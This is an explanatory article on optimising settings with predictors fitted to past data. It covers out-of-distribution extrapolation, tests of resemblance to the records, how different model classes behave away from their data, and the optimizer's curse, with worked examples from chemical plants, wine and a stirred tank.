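# Out-of-distribution extrapolation in learned predictors: when to trust settings optimised on a model of past data

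## Choosing settings with a model fitted to past data

Optimisation over a learned predictor uses records of how a process ran before to choose how to run it next. Each record pairs inputs with an outcome, such as a chemical reactor's temperature and feed rates with the profit it earned, or a product's price with the number of units sold. A statistical or machine-learning method fits a model, called the predictor, to these records. The predictor estimates the outcome for any combination of inputs, including untried ones, and a search program (the optimiser) looks for the combination with the best predicted outcome. This is useful because a prediction takes a fraction of a second, while a trial on the real process may take days and can spoil product or damage equipment.

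The search often ends at a combination of settings unlike any in the records, where the predictor may be badly wrong without any visible sign of error. This problem arises wherever people optimise a fitted model. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) describes it in chemistry and process engineering, and *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes it in the design of drugs, materials and proteins.

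The practice has several names. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call it offline optimisation, because the search may use only existing data. Operations researchers call it constraint learning or predictive-model embedded optimisation, and engineers usually call the predictor a surrogate.

### Records, predictor and recommendation

The inputs divide into settings and context. Settings are the inputs a decision maker can choose, such as a temperature, a flow or a price. Context covers the rest: the weather, the quality of the feedstock, the season. Write x for the settings, c for the context and f(x, c) for the true relation, meaning the outcome that the process would deliver on average with those inputs. Nobody knows f. The records supply a limited number of noisy readings of it, and the fitted predictor f̂ (read "f-hat") stands in for it. On a day with context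 c, the optimiser returns

x̂ = the allowed settings x with the largest f̂(x, c),

and x̂ is the recommendation. Where the outcome is a cost, the optimiser looks for the smallest value instead and the signs below reverse.

For example, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical, from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. The optimiser can change five settings: the three feed rates, the fraction of leftover gas recycled to the reactor, and the reactor temperature. Prices belong to the context because the operator cannot choose them. Feeding faster makes more product until the gas passes through too quickly to react, and recycling more gas can raise the yield but uses energy, so the best settings lie between the extremes. Because the plant is simulated, Dake and colleagues could compute the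 optimum, which the operator of a real plant would not have for comparison. It has a reactor temperature of 427 kelvin and 57 per cent of the gas recycled, and gives a profit of about 293 dollars a second.

The recommended setting and its context have to resemble the records as a pair, (x̂, c). A cooling plant's records may include many days with the fans at low speed and many days of extreme heat, but no day with both. The predictor then has no data for running the fans slowly in a heatwave, even though the setting itself is routine.

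Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that inputs and parameters swap roles between fitting and optimisation. Fitting keeps the inputs at their recorded values and adjusts the model's parameters until the predictions match the recorded outcomes. Optimisation keeps the parameters fixed and changes the inputs, which can move far from the records unless someone adds a rule to keep them close.

### The prediction gap and the distance to the true best

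The prediction gap is the difference between the predicted and the true outcome at the recommendation:

prediction gap = f̂(x̂, c) − f(x̂, c).

Suppose the predictor gives a yield of 94 per cent at the recommended settings, x̂, and the plant delivers 81. The gap between the predicted and actual yield is 13 points. If the best available settings, x⋆, would have delivered 88, the recommendation falls 7 points short of what the plant could do. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this shortfall the regret, which is distinct from the gap.

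Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, give the different errors separate names. The "function value error" is the size of the prediction gap, and the "optimal solution error" is the distance between the settings x̂ and x⋆. The "optimal value error" is the difference between the predicted outcome and the best attainable one, here 94 − 88 = 6. This last error can mislead because it equals the gap minus the shortfall, and the two can cancel. If the predictor had given 88 at x̂, the optimal value error would have been zero, but the plant would still have delivered 81.

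The money lost by using the model's setting x̂ instead of the true best setting x⋆ depends on how sharp the optimum is, as well as on the distance between them. Running a reactor 15 degrees off the best temperature may lose almost nothing if the optimum is broad, but may ruin the batch if it is sharp.

One trial at the recommended settings measures the prediction gap, up to measurement noise. The shortfall is harder to measure because it depends on x⋆, which is usually unknown outside simulations and exhaustive benchmarks. A small prediction gap does not prove that the choice was good, because a predictor that leads the optimiser back to last year's settings will probably predict their outcome well but may leave a large improvement undiscovered.

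### What accuracy on held-out records covers

The usual check on a predictor is to set aside part of the records, perhaps 30 per cent, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-out outcomes. A common summary is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average every time. This soundly tests whether the predictor's error is small, on average, for new inputs that arise the way the recorded ones did. The inputs in a plant's records arose from its operators' habits, its safety rules and its past targets. If P is the distribution of those inputs, the held-out error estimates the average of (f̂ − f)² over P, apart from noise in the outcomes. An optimiser, however, selects a single input because f̂ is high there, rather than drawing inputs from P.

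Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. In covariate shift, new inputs follow a different distribution from the old ones, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a hospital with elderly patients adopts a model that another hospital fitted to younger ones. Ordinarily the new inputs don't depend on which records happened to be in the training data, whereas inputs chosen by an optimiser do. The optimiser searches using a predictor fitted to those records, so a different sample could have led it to a different input. Fannjiang and colleagues conclude that the error at such inputs has an "unknown and possibly complex relationship" with the error on the training data. *Beyond the training set* (2023) includes an example in which the error grows steeply along the optimiser's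 path while the predicted scores stay high.

Ma and Zhao proved that a predictor may recommend the worst available candidate even when its R² is arbitrarily close to 1, and may recommend the best when its R² is far below zero. For example, if 10,000 candidate settings have true outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, a predictor could be exact for all of them except the worst, for which it predicts 1.1. Its R² over the candidates would be about 0.9985, and a random check of 100 candidates would miss the error 99% of the time, but the optimiser would pick that candidate and get an outcome of 0. A predictor that returns ten times the true outcome plus 100 would have an R² far below zero, but it ranks the candidates correctly, so the optimiser would pick the true best, with a shortfall of zero and a prediction gap of 109.

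Constructed examples like these show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Dake and colleagues give a less contrived example. They fitted two kinds of neural-network model to data from their simulated plant. The hybrid keeps the known mass balances and learns only the reaction rates, while the black box learns the behaviour of the whole reactor. On held-out runs, the typical error was about 2 per cent of the mean concentration for hybrids that learned from concentration measurements and about 5 per cent for the black box. Twenty networks with different random starting weights gave nearly the same predictions. But the recommended settings lost up to about 30 per cent of the attainable profit with the hybrid and over 50 per cent with the black box. The search stayed within the ranges of the training data, so a recommendation can fail without being unusual. It is still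 worth checking for unusual recommendations, because the check needs only the recorded inputs and no knowledge of f.

The search for better outcomes also leads away from the records because the settings with the highest outcomes may be ones that the data cover poorly, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out. Fannjiang and Listgarten treat this as the basic dilemma of design by machine learning. Staying exactly where the records are is safe but finds nothing new. Anyone who wants a result better than all those on record has to consider inputs away from the training data, where a fitted model deserves the least trust.

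### The wine example

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) uses wine to illustrate the problem. A producer has records of many wines' chemical measurements (pH, fixed acidity, residual sugar and so on) and quality scores. Shi and colleagues fitted a neural network to predict the score, then searched for the measurements with the highest predicted score. The search returned high fixed acidity together with high pH. This combination goes against the pattern in the recorded wines, where pH tends to fall as acidity rises because a lower pH means a more acidic liquid.

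Public data on red wine give an idea of how strong the pattern is, though Shi and colleagues may have used a different file. Zaza, Atemkeng and Hamlomo (2023), in *Wine feature importance and quality prediction*, describe 1,599 wines with eleven measurements each. Fixed acidity ranges from 4.6 to 15.9 and pH from 2.74 to 4.01. *Empirical study of seven data mining algorithms on different characteristics of datasets* reports a correlation of −0.68 between the two, the strongest of any pair of measurements.

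Shi and colleagues find that the recommended wine may be impossible to make. They also find that even if someone could make it, the predicted score would be unreliable, because the network had no comparable wines to learn from.

The network was trained to predict the score from the measurements, which does not require it to learn which measurements occur together, even when the correlation is obvious. People choose predictors for their overall accuracy, which does not test for this either. Adding the missing chemistry by hand is also hard. Eleven measurements form 55 pairs and 165 triples, some of the relations may be strongly non-linear or unknown to the modeller, and Shi and colleagues warn that rules for every pair can constrain the search too much. When they instead required the answer to resemble the recorded wines, the optimiser returned a combination that was closer to the data and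 consistent with the chemistry.

### Three grades of resemblance

A requirement that settings resemble past data can't be enforced until "resemble" is defined. Under principles the OECD adopted in 2004, a model used in regulation to predict a chemical's properties from its structure should have a "defined domain of applicability". *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) compares the usual ways of defining that domain, and the main ones can be applied to settings of any kind.

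The most lenient test is whether each input lies between its smallest and largest recorded values, so the settings that pass form a box. This is easy to compute, but it ignores correlation because it treats each input separately. A wine with high acidity and high pH passes if one recorded wine had high acidity and another had high pH, even if no wine had both.

A stricter test is whether a point lies in the convex hull of the records, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With two inputs, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the plotted points. With any number of inputs, a point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The hull excludes the empty corners of the box but includes any holes within the data. If a plant has run in two distinct regimes, every blend of the two lies in the hull, even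 if nobody has ever run one. With many inputs, the test becomes too strict and rejects ordinary cases. Zhu and Burer cite an argument by Balestriero and colleagues that, with a hundred or more variables, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the earlier ones.

The third test measures how densely the records lie around a point. It uses a density estimator, a model of how often inputs like a given one occur in the training data, and accepts points in the region of highest density that holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 95 per cent. A good estimate leaves out empty areas that the hull includes, and its region can follow a curved or indented edge in the data. The region can extend beyond the hull, because a point just outside the outermost records can still have many records near it, but this test is usually the strictest of the three.

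An input that passes a stated test at a stated threshold is in-distribution by that test, and one that fails is out-of-distribution (OOD). Extrapolation means predicting outside the region that the data cover, so whether a prediction counts as extrapolation depends on how one defines that region. *Mixture‐Quantitative Structure–Property Relationship Approaches for Jet Fuel‐Component Blends*, a review of models for fuels, says that the modeller can no longer control the prediction error for a molecule outside a model's domain. A validity domain is the set of inputs within which an optimiser is allowed to use the predictor, and any of these tests can define one.

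### A worked case with two correlated settings

If operators have nearly always raised and lowered a vessel's temperature and pressure together, the two settings might have a correlation of 0.9 in the records. With each setting standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both pass the range test on any sizeable set of records, because each setting is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. Both points are also the same straight-line distance from the centre, 2.12.

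Mahalanobis distance tells them apart. It measures how far a point lies from the mean of the data, in units of the data's own spread in that direction. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the vector of means and C the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For two standardised inputs with correlation r this becomes

D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2r·x₁·x₂) / (1 − r²).

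With r = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. At (1.5, 1.5), the numerator is 2.25 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0.45, which gives D² ≈ 2.4. At (1.5, −1.5), the last term changes sign, so the numerator rises to 8.55 and D² = 45.

The difference comes from the shape of the data. The two settings tend to rise together, so the plotted records form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. The standard deviation is about 1.38 along that diagonal and about 0.32 across it. A step of 2.12 from the centre is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations along the diagonal, but about 6.7 across it.

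Using the distance to accept or reject a point requires a cut-off. Shi and colleagues note that if the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs. For two inputs, 95 per cent of records then have a D² below 5.99. The point (1.5, 1.5) is well within that limit, and about 31 per cent of records lie further out. The point (1.5, −1.5) is far beyond it, at a distance that only about one record in six billion would reach. It also lies outside the hull of any realistic set of such records, because the hull extends in each direction only as far as the most extreme record.

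The 95 per cent level is a convention. Analysts also use 99 and 99.9 per cent, which put the cut-off for two inputs at 9.21 and 13.8, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for setting distance thresholds. The choice doesn't change the result here, but a point with a D² of 8 would be outside the 95 per cent cut-off and inside the other two.

The wine measurements show the same pattern, but with a negative correlation. Using the means and standard deviations that Zaza and colleagues report and a correlation of −0.68, a wine with a fixed acidity of 11.8 and a pH of 3.0 has a D² of about 4.8. A wine with the same acidity and a pH of 3.6, still well within the recorded range, has a D² of about 25. Real wine data are not exactly normal, so the 5.99 threshold is only a rough guide, but the difference between the two wines does not depend on that threshold.

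Mahalanobis distance can also mislead, because it uses one mean and one covariance matrix to describe the records as a single oval cloud, even when they form separate groups. Suppose the vessel ran half the time near (0.95, 0.95) and half the time near (−0.95, −0.95), with normal scatter around both points and a standard deviation of about 0.32 in each setting. The overall means, standard deviations and correlation are practically the same as before. The point (0, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, and lies inside both the box and the hull. But it falls between the two regimes, where the density of records is several thousand times lower than at the centre of either. Of the tests described here, only the one based on density rejects it.

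## What models predict where they have no data

A resemblance test can flag an unfamiliar setting, but it doesn't show what the predictor will return there. The data largely determine predictions for settings close to the records, but the model's mathematical form determines them for settings far away. Two models whose predictions match on every record can therefore give completely different predictions for an untried setting.

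### Five models of the same four records

Suppose a chemist runs a reaction in a well-stirred tank and varies only the residence time t, the average time that material spends in the tank. The conversion, meaning the share of raw material that reacts, is 33.3 per cent at 1 minute, 50 at 2 minutes, 60 at 3 and 66.7 at 4. These invented records follow the textbook equation for a simple (first-order) reaction in such a tank,

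conversion = kt / (1 + kt),

with a rate constant k of 0.5 per minute. Each of the five models below passes exactly through all four points, so comparing them with the records cannot separate them.

| Model | Conversion at 5 minutes (%) | Conversion at 8 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 73.3 | 126.7 |
| ReLU network that joins the records with straight segments | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Regression tree with one record per leaf | 66.7 | 66.7 |
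| Gaussian process with a prior mean of 52.5 and a length scale of 1 minute | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| Tank equation, with k fitted to the records | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| True value | 71.4 | 80.0 |

One minute past the last record, every model is within 9 percentage points of the true conversion. At 8 minutes, the cubic predicts a conversion above 100 per cent, which is impossible, and the Gaussian process predicts a lower conversion than the tank had already reached at 3 minutes.

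### Polynomials and trees

Linear regression continues the same slope for ever. A polynomial bends, and far from the data its highest power outgrows the other terms. The polynomial also magnifies small errors in the records. If the measurement at 4 minutes were one point too high, the cubic's prediction at 8 minutes would rise by 35 points. The same error would raise the network's prediction by 5 points, the tree's by 1, and the tank equation's by less than 0.2. The tank equation changes so little because its only constant is fitted to all four records.

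A regression tree uses thresholds to sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average recorded outcome in the input's leaf. Every input past the last threshold falls in the outermost leaf, so the prediction is constant from there on. A random forest averages many trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that the forest's prediction is always a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so it cannot leave their range. Boosting sums small trees instead of averaging them, but each tree is constant past its last threshold, so the sum is constant too.

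Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trained models on simulated buildings with glazing of up to 25 per cent, then used them to predict the heating load at 40 per cent. The true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. A random forest predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25 per cent glazing. A group of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. In the experiments in *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest likewise did worst of four methods well outside the training data, and a variant that fits a straight line locally did much better.

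A forest cannot predict an outcome outside the range of those in its training data. This prevents absurd predictions like the cubic's, but it also makes the forest useless for judging whether an untried setting would beat the best one on record.

### ReLU networks

Each unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns it if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so each unit has a boundary where it switches on or off. Any straight path away from the data eventually crosses its last boundary. Beyond that point no unit switches again, and the prediction changes at a constant rate along the path.

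This argument doesn't establish how far out the last boundary lies, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that predictions become almost linear just outside the training range. When they fitted lines to the predictions there, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its limit at a rate inversely proportional to the distance. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

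Even when the true relation is linear, the training data must cover every direction from the origin for a network to extrapolate well. Xu and colleagues found small errors when the data met this condition, and much larger ones when one input was constant or some inputs took only one sign. Plant records often nearly break this condition. For the vessel whose temperature and pressure rise together, the network's slope towards high temperature and low pressure depends largely on chance details of training.

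A network's architecture affects how it extrapolates. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. They proved that one such step keeps the average prediction of a very wide network within fixed limits at any distance from the data, whereas without it the prediction can grow without limit. They then trained networks on smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for those without it, although both were about equally accurate on familiar proteins. They warn that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, because some relations do keep rising.

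Networks that take images or text can instead drift towards a constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in tests on eight datasets, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was close to the best single guess that ignores the input, which for a squared-error loss is the average outcome. They traced the drift to the inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the learned weights. The signal then shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed offsets dominate the output. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

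This does not contradict Xu and colleagues, who studied inputs that grow ever larger along a straight line, because a noisy or redrawn photograph is unfamiliar without being larger. A plant model with a dozen numerical settings is probably closer to the case they studied.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean m(x), which is the prediction before any data, and a kernel K, which sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. After fitting to n records, it predicts

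f̂(x) = m(x) + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the recorded inputs and the α's are weights computed from the data. With the usual kernels, K falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. Far from all the records every term but the first vanishes, and the prediction returns to the prior mean. In the tank example that mean is 52.5, the average of the four records.

The kernel's length scale controls how soon this happens. With a length scale of 2 minutes instead of 1, the prediction at 8 minutes is 61.2, and it doesn't fall to 52.5 until about 12 minutes. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) shows that all regular kernels that depend only on the separation between inputs eventually bring the prediction back to the prior mean.

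An analyst who wants a Gaussian process to extrapolate has to put the trend into the mean or the kernel. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, designed kernels that pick up repeating patterns, and used them to extend records of atmospheric carbon dioxide and airline passenger numbers far beyond the data. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates both the mean and the kernel from a collection of earlier records. On atmospheric data, this method's typical error was 21 per cent lower than that of a kernel designed by an expert.

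Extra flexibility does not make up for a wrong trend. In a study of atomic nuclei, *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares Gaussian processes whose mean functions include a physical formula with ones whose mean functions do not. Outside the training region, the predictions of a model without the physics deviated significantly from the data. The paper also tested neural-network means and kernels with hundreds of parameters or more, and concluded that the form of the function matters far more than the number of parameters.

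### Pretrained models for tables

Since 2025 some analysts have used a pretrained network instead of fitting a new model to each dataset. The best known is TabPFN, which its developers trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The user supplies a table of records, and the network predicts new rows. Its behaviour away from the records depends on what it learned from the synthetic data, so researchers have to discover it by experiment.

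In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested version 2 of the model on simple functions. They gave it data between −1 and 1 and asked for predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. Outside the data, TabPFN's predictions stayed near the last recorded outcome, much as a tree's would, while a Gaussian process's predictions quickly returned to its prior mean of zero. TabPFN also predicted wider ranges of outcomes away from the data.

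Version 2.5 did better in *TabularMath* (2026), which uses tables generated by computer programs from school mathematics problems. On targets beyond the training range, its median R² was 0.76, the only positive score among nine methods for tabular data. But only 7.8 per cent of these predictions were exactly right, and in 70 of the 100 problem families none were. It seems to have followed the general trend without recovering the rule behind it. That may be enough to find a promising region, but not to rely on a predicted yield. The developers have since released versions 3 and 3.5, which may extrapolate differently.

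### Models with physical equations inside

A physical law can hold far outside the conditions in which anyone collected data. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) gives the example of a network trained only on smooth fluid flow, which predicts turbulent flow very badly, while the Navier–Stokes equations describe both. To get some of this benefit, researchers build hybrid models, which include the known physics explicitly and learn only what is missing.

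Building known science into a model often helps. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) describes a hybrid that learns only the unknown part of the reaction kinetics. With as few as 10 data points, it kept tracking a reference simulation beyond the training period, and did so better than two purely data-driven models. *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (2026) compares two models trained on speeds under 30 miles an hour, one with a physics-based kernel and one without. The physics-based model was more accurate at every training set size. More data at the same low speeds did not close the gap, as one would expect if the other model lacked the right form of the relation.

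The learned part of a hybrid model still extrapolates like any other model of its class. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), a physical model with a learned correction became less accurate when temperatures went beyond the training range, while the physical model alone kept about the same error. The correction had been useful within the training range, but nothing constrained it outside that range.

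In Dake and colleagues' vinyl acetate study, not knowing the form of the rate law did much more harm than not knowing its constants. Their hybrid model, which used a neural network in place of the rate law, lost up to about 30 per cent of the profit. As a control, they replaced the network with a rate law of the correct form and estimated its nine constants from about 0.25 per cent of the data. With 1 per cent measurement noise, this model's recommendation lost only 1.28 per cent. Neither model had to extrapolate, so the correct form is valuable even within the range of the data.

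### Two senses of "confident"

People call a wrong prediction confident in two senses. In the first, the model returns a single number with no warning. The cubic's 126.7 per cent comes in the same format as its correct value of 60 at 3 minutes. A chemist would reject 126.7 because conversion cannot exceed 100 per cent, but would have no such reason to doubt the network's 93.3.

In the second sense, the model gives a probability or an interval, but the probability is too high or the interval too narrow. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens with ReLU classifiers, which assign inputs to classes such as "pass" and "fail". The network computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the leading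 class is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead over the other score. Far from the data, both scores follow straight lines, so the lead keeps growing unless their slopes are equal. If the lead starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the stated probability is 73 per cent after 2 units, 99.3 after 10 and 99.995 after 20, although no data support the increase.

The theorem covers almost every direction, but it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem is compatible with the opposite result from Kang and colleagues, whose image classifiers became less certain on unfamiliar pictures. Hein and colleagues also proved that classifiers based on radial basis functions, which fade with distance much as a Gaussian process kernel does, give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data.

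Adding an interval to a numerical prediction removes the first kind of false confidence but can introduce the second. Lawal and colleagues tested 11 methods that always return a 95 per cent interval. On five engineering datasets where the models had to extrapolate, the intervals contained the true value only 46 per cent of the time on average. For the heavily glazed buildings, the tree-based intervals contained it 2 to 4 per cent of the time. A tree takes its prediction and its interval from the same outermost leaf, so neither changes as the true value moves away. A Gaussian process widens its interval with distance from the training data, but its kernel determines by how much, without any data from the new region.

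### When an untested input gets a correct prediction

Some predictions for untested inputs are accurate. The tank equation is exactly right at 8 minutes, although nobody has run the tank for longer than 4. Xu and colleagues found that neural networks can also extrapolate well when their units resemble the true relation. Networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones failed because the extra layers produce higher powers.

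How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the process being modelled. Lawal and colleagues trained models of a power plant's output on the coolest 75 per cent of hours and tested them on the hottest 25 per cent. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4. With the same methods, the typical error in predicting the water resistance of yacht hulls grew by a factor of 70 at speeds above the training range. Resistance rises steeply at high speed, and the training data did not include that rise.

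The records alone rarely show whether a model's assumptions will hold outside the range they cover. An equation for a reversible reaction in a long tube, 73 × (1 − e^(−0.59t)), fits all four tank records to within one percentage point, but at 8 minutes it gives 72.3 per cent instead of 80. With measurement errors of about a point, the chemist could not choose between the two equations from the data, and would have to know that the vessel is a stirred tank and that the reaction does not reverse. Tuning on past data does not solve this. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, improvements on held-out training data predicted improvements on similar inputs, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the most severe shifts.

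A better check, which Lawal and colleagues recommend, is to hold back the records at one end of the range instead of a random selection. Fitted only to the first three tank records, the tank equation correctly predicts 66.7 per cent at 4 minutes, while the tube equation predicts 64.7, straight segments 70 and the tree 60. This shows that the tree predicts poorly beyond its data and casts doubt on the straight segments, but with noisy measurements it barely separates the two equations. It also tests only one minute beyond the data. If the product starts to break down after 6 minutes, a model that passes at 4 could still be wrong at 8.

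## Why optimisation seeks out a model's errors

A model's wrong predictions do more harm in optimisation because the optimiser finds them far more often than it would by chance. Every fitted predictor gives predictions that are too high for some settings and too low for others. The optimiser compares settings only by their predictions, and each prediction is the true outcome plus an error. A setting can therefore rank first because its true outcome is high or because its error is large and positive, and usually both contribute. As a result, the prediction for the recommended setting tends to be too high, even if the errors average zero over all the settings compared.

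This can happen even at familiar settings. Dake and colleagues kept their search within the ranges of the training data and still lost over half the attainable profit with their black-box model. Unfamiliar settings make the problem worse, because the model's errors there are usually larger.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The paper is about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that alternative should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate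 is unbiased.

The disappointment shrinks when one alternative is clearly better, because the choice then depends mostly on true values rather than on errors in the estimates. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the best alternative is chosen 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published a year after the original paper, which greatly understated the expected disappointment as 0.22 and 0.05.

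When all the alternatives are equally good, the prediction gap is largest but the shortfall is zero, since any choice would have done just as well. The harm then comes from believing the prediction. For example, a plant manager might buy new equipment to achieve a gain that doesn't exist.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the corrected value is

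average + w × (prediction − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true outcomes among the candidates and σ that of the errors. If τ is 1 and σ is 2, then w is 0.2, and a prediction 10 points above the average becomes 2 points above it. When σ is the same for every candidate, this changes the forecast but not the choice. When σ varies, the choice can change too. A second candidate predicted at only 6 points above the average, but with a σ of 1, has a w of 0.5 and a corrected lead of 3 points, so it overtakes the first.

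The correction's accuracy depends on the values used for τ and σ. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates τ from the candidates as a group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a retrospective blog post, reports that both Smith and Winkler and an overlapping paper published a year after theirs used this method. But the records provide the least information about σ at untried settings.

### How the gap grows with the number of candidates

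An optimiser compares many more than three candidates. Ma and Zhao proved bounds on how much this matters. They assume that the error at each candidate has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Screening N candidates then inflates the winner's prediction by at most

2σ√(ln N)

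on average. This holds however the errors at different candidates depend on one another.

Suppose 1,000 settings would all give a yield of 80 per cent, and the predictor's errors are independent and normal with a σ of 2 points. The highest predicted yield will average about 86.5 per cent, which is 6.5 points too high. A setting picked at random has about a one in 1,700 chance of being over-predicted by that much. The bound for this case is 10.5 points, so it holds but is loose.

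| Candidates compared | Average over-prediction of the winner (σ = 2, independent normal errors) | Ma and Zhao's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 14.9 |

The growth is slow, since going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only half as much again. The growth is still real, because Ma and Zhao also proved a lower bound that grows at the same rate when the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. For 1,000 candidates, this lower bound is 3.9 points.

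A predictor's errors at neighbouring settings are rarely independent. If it is 3 points too high at 180 degrees, it is probably about 3 points too high at 181. Searching a fine grid of a million settings may therefore inflate the best prediction only as much as searching a much smaller set of settings with independent errors.

The assumption of mean-zero errors is more doubtful. A flexible model that fits well may roughly satisfy it within the data, but away from the data the model's form can make all the predictions in a region too high or all too low, as it did with the cubic polynomial that predicted a conversion of 126.7 per cent. The bound doesn't apply to such errors, and the gap can be as large as the model's form allows.

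### Why unfamiliar settings win so often

Even if the model's errors average zero everywhere, they can lead the search to pick settings outside the training data if they are larger there. Suppose that ten of the same 1,000 equally good settings lie outside the training data, and that σ is 10 for those ten instead of 2. The search then picks one of the ten about 95 per cent of the time, although they make up 1 per cent of the candidates. The average over-prediction for the chosen setting rises from 6.5 points to about 15.5.

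The large errors go in both directions, so about half of the ten settings have predictions that are too low. Those settings are not chosen, so their errors go unnoticed. Of the ten, only those with predictions that are too high reach the top of the list. The same selection explains why a recommended setting is often unusual, even when nothing about the process favours unusual settings.

The truly best settings may also lie outside the data, in which case the predictor has to recognise them without having seen any like them. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how often a predictor ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their upper bound on this ranking error includes a term that grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. An upper bound can't show that the error itself grows,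 but their experiment suggests that it can. They trained predictors on the worst 60 per cent of designs sampled from the Branin function, a standard two-variable test problem with three peaks. A predictor trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, flattened the surface and missed some of the high-scoring area. Ranking mistakes became more common as the comparison included designs further from the data.

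### When one prediction in a thousand is badly wrong

Many predictors are accurate nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose a predictor greatly overstates the outcome for a share p of candidates, and that any such candidate beats all the others. The winner of a screen of N independently drawn candidates is then one of the bad ones unless the screen contains none, so the chance of a bad winner is

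1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate has a 0.1 per cent chance of a bad prediction, the chance of at least one bad prediction is about 1 per cent for 10 candidates, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. A check of 100 random candidates would therefore find no bad predictions about 90 per cent of the time.

The formula gives the worst case, since an overstated candidate may still not be predicted high enough to win. Ma and Zhao measured how close real predictors come to it. They used three tasks where they knew the true outcome of every candidate: 1,152 configurations of one machine-learning program, 576 of another, and a public benchmark of 15,625 neural-network designs. Across several hundred combinations of predictor, training data and screen size, the share of bad winners ranged from zero to nearly the worst case. On the second task, two linear models fitted the same way overstated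 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of candidates by more than the chosen tolerance. In screens of 1,000 candidates, the winner was always overstated with one of these models and never with the other.

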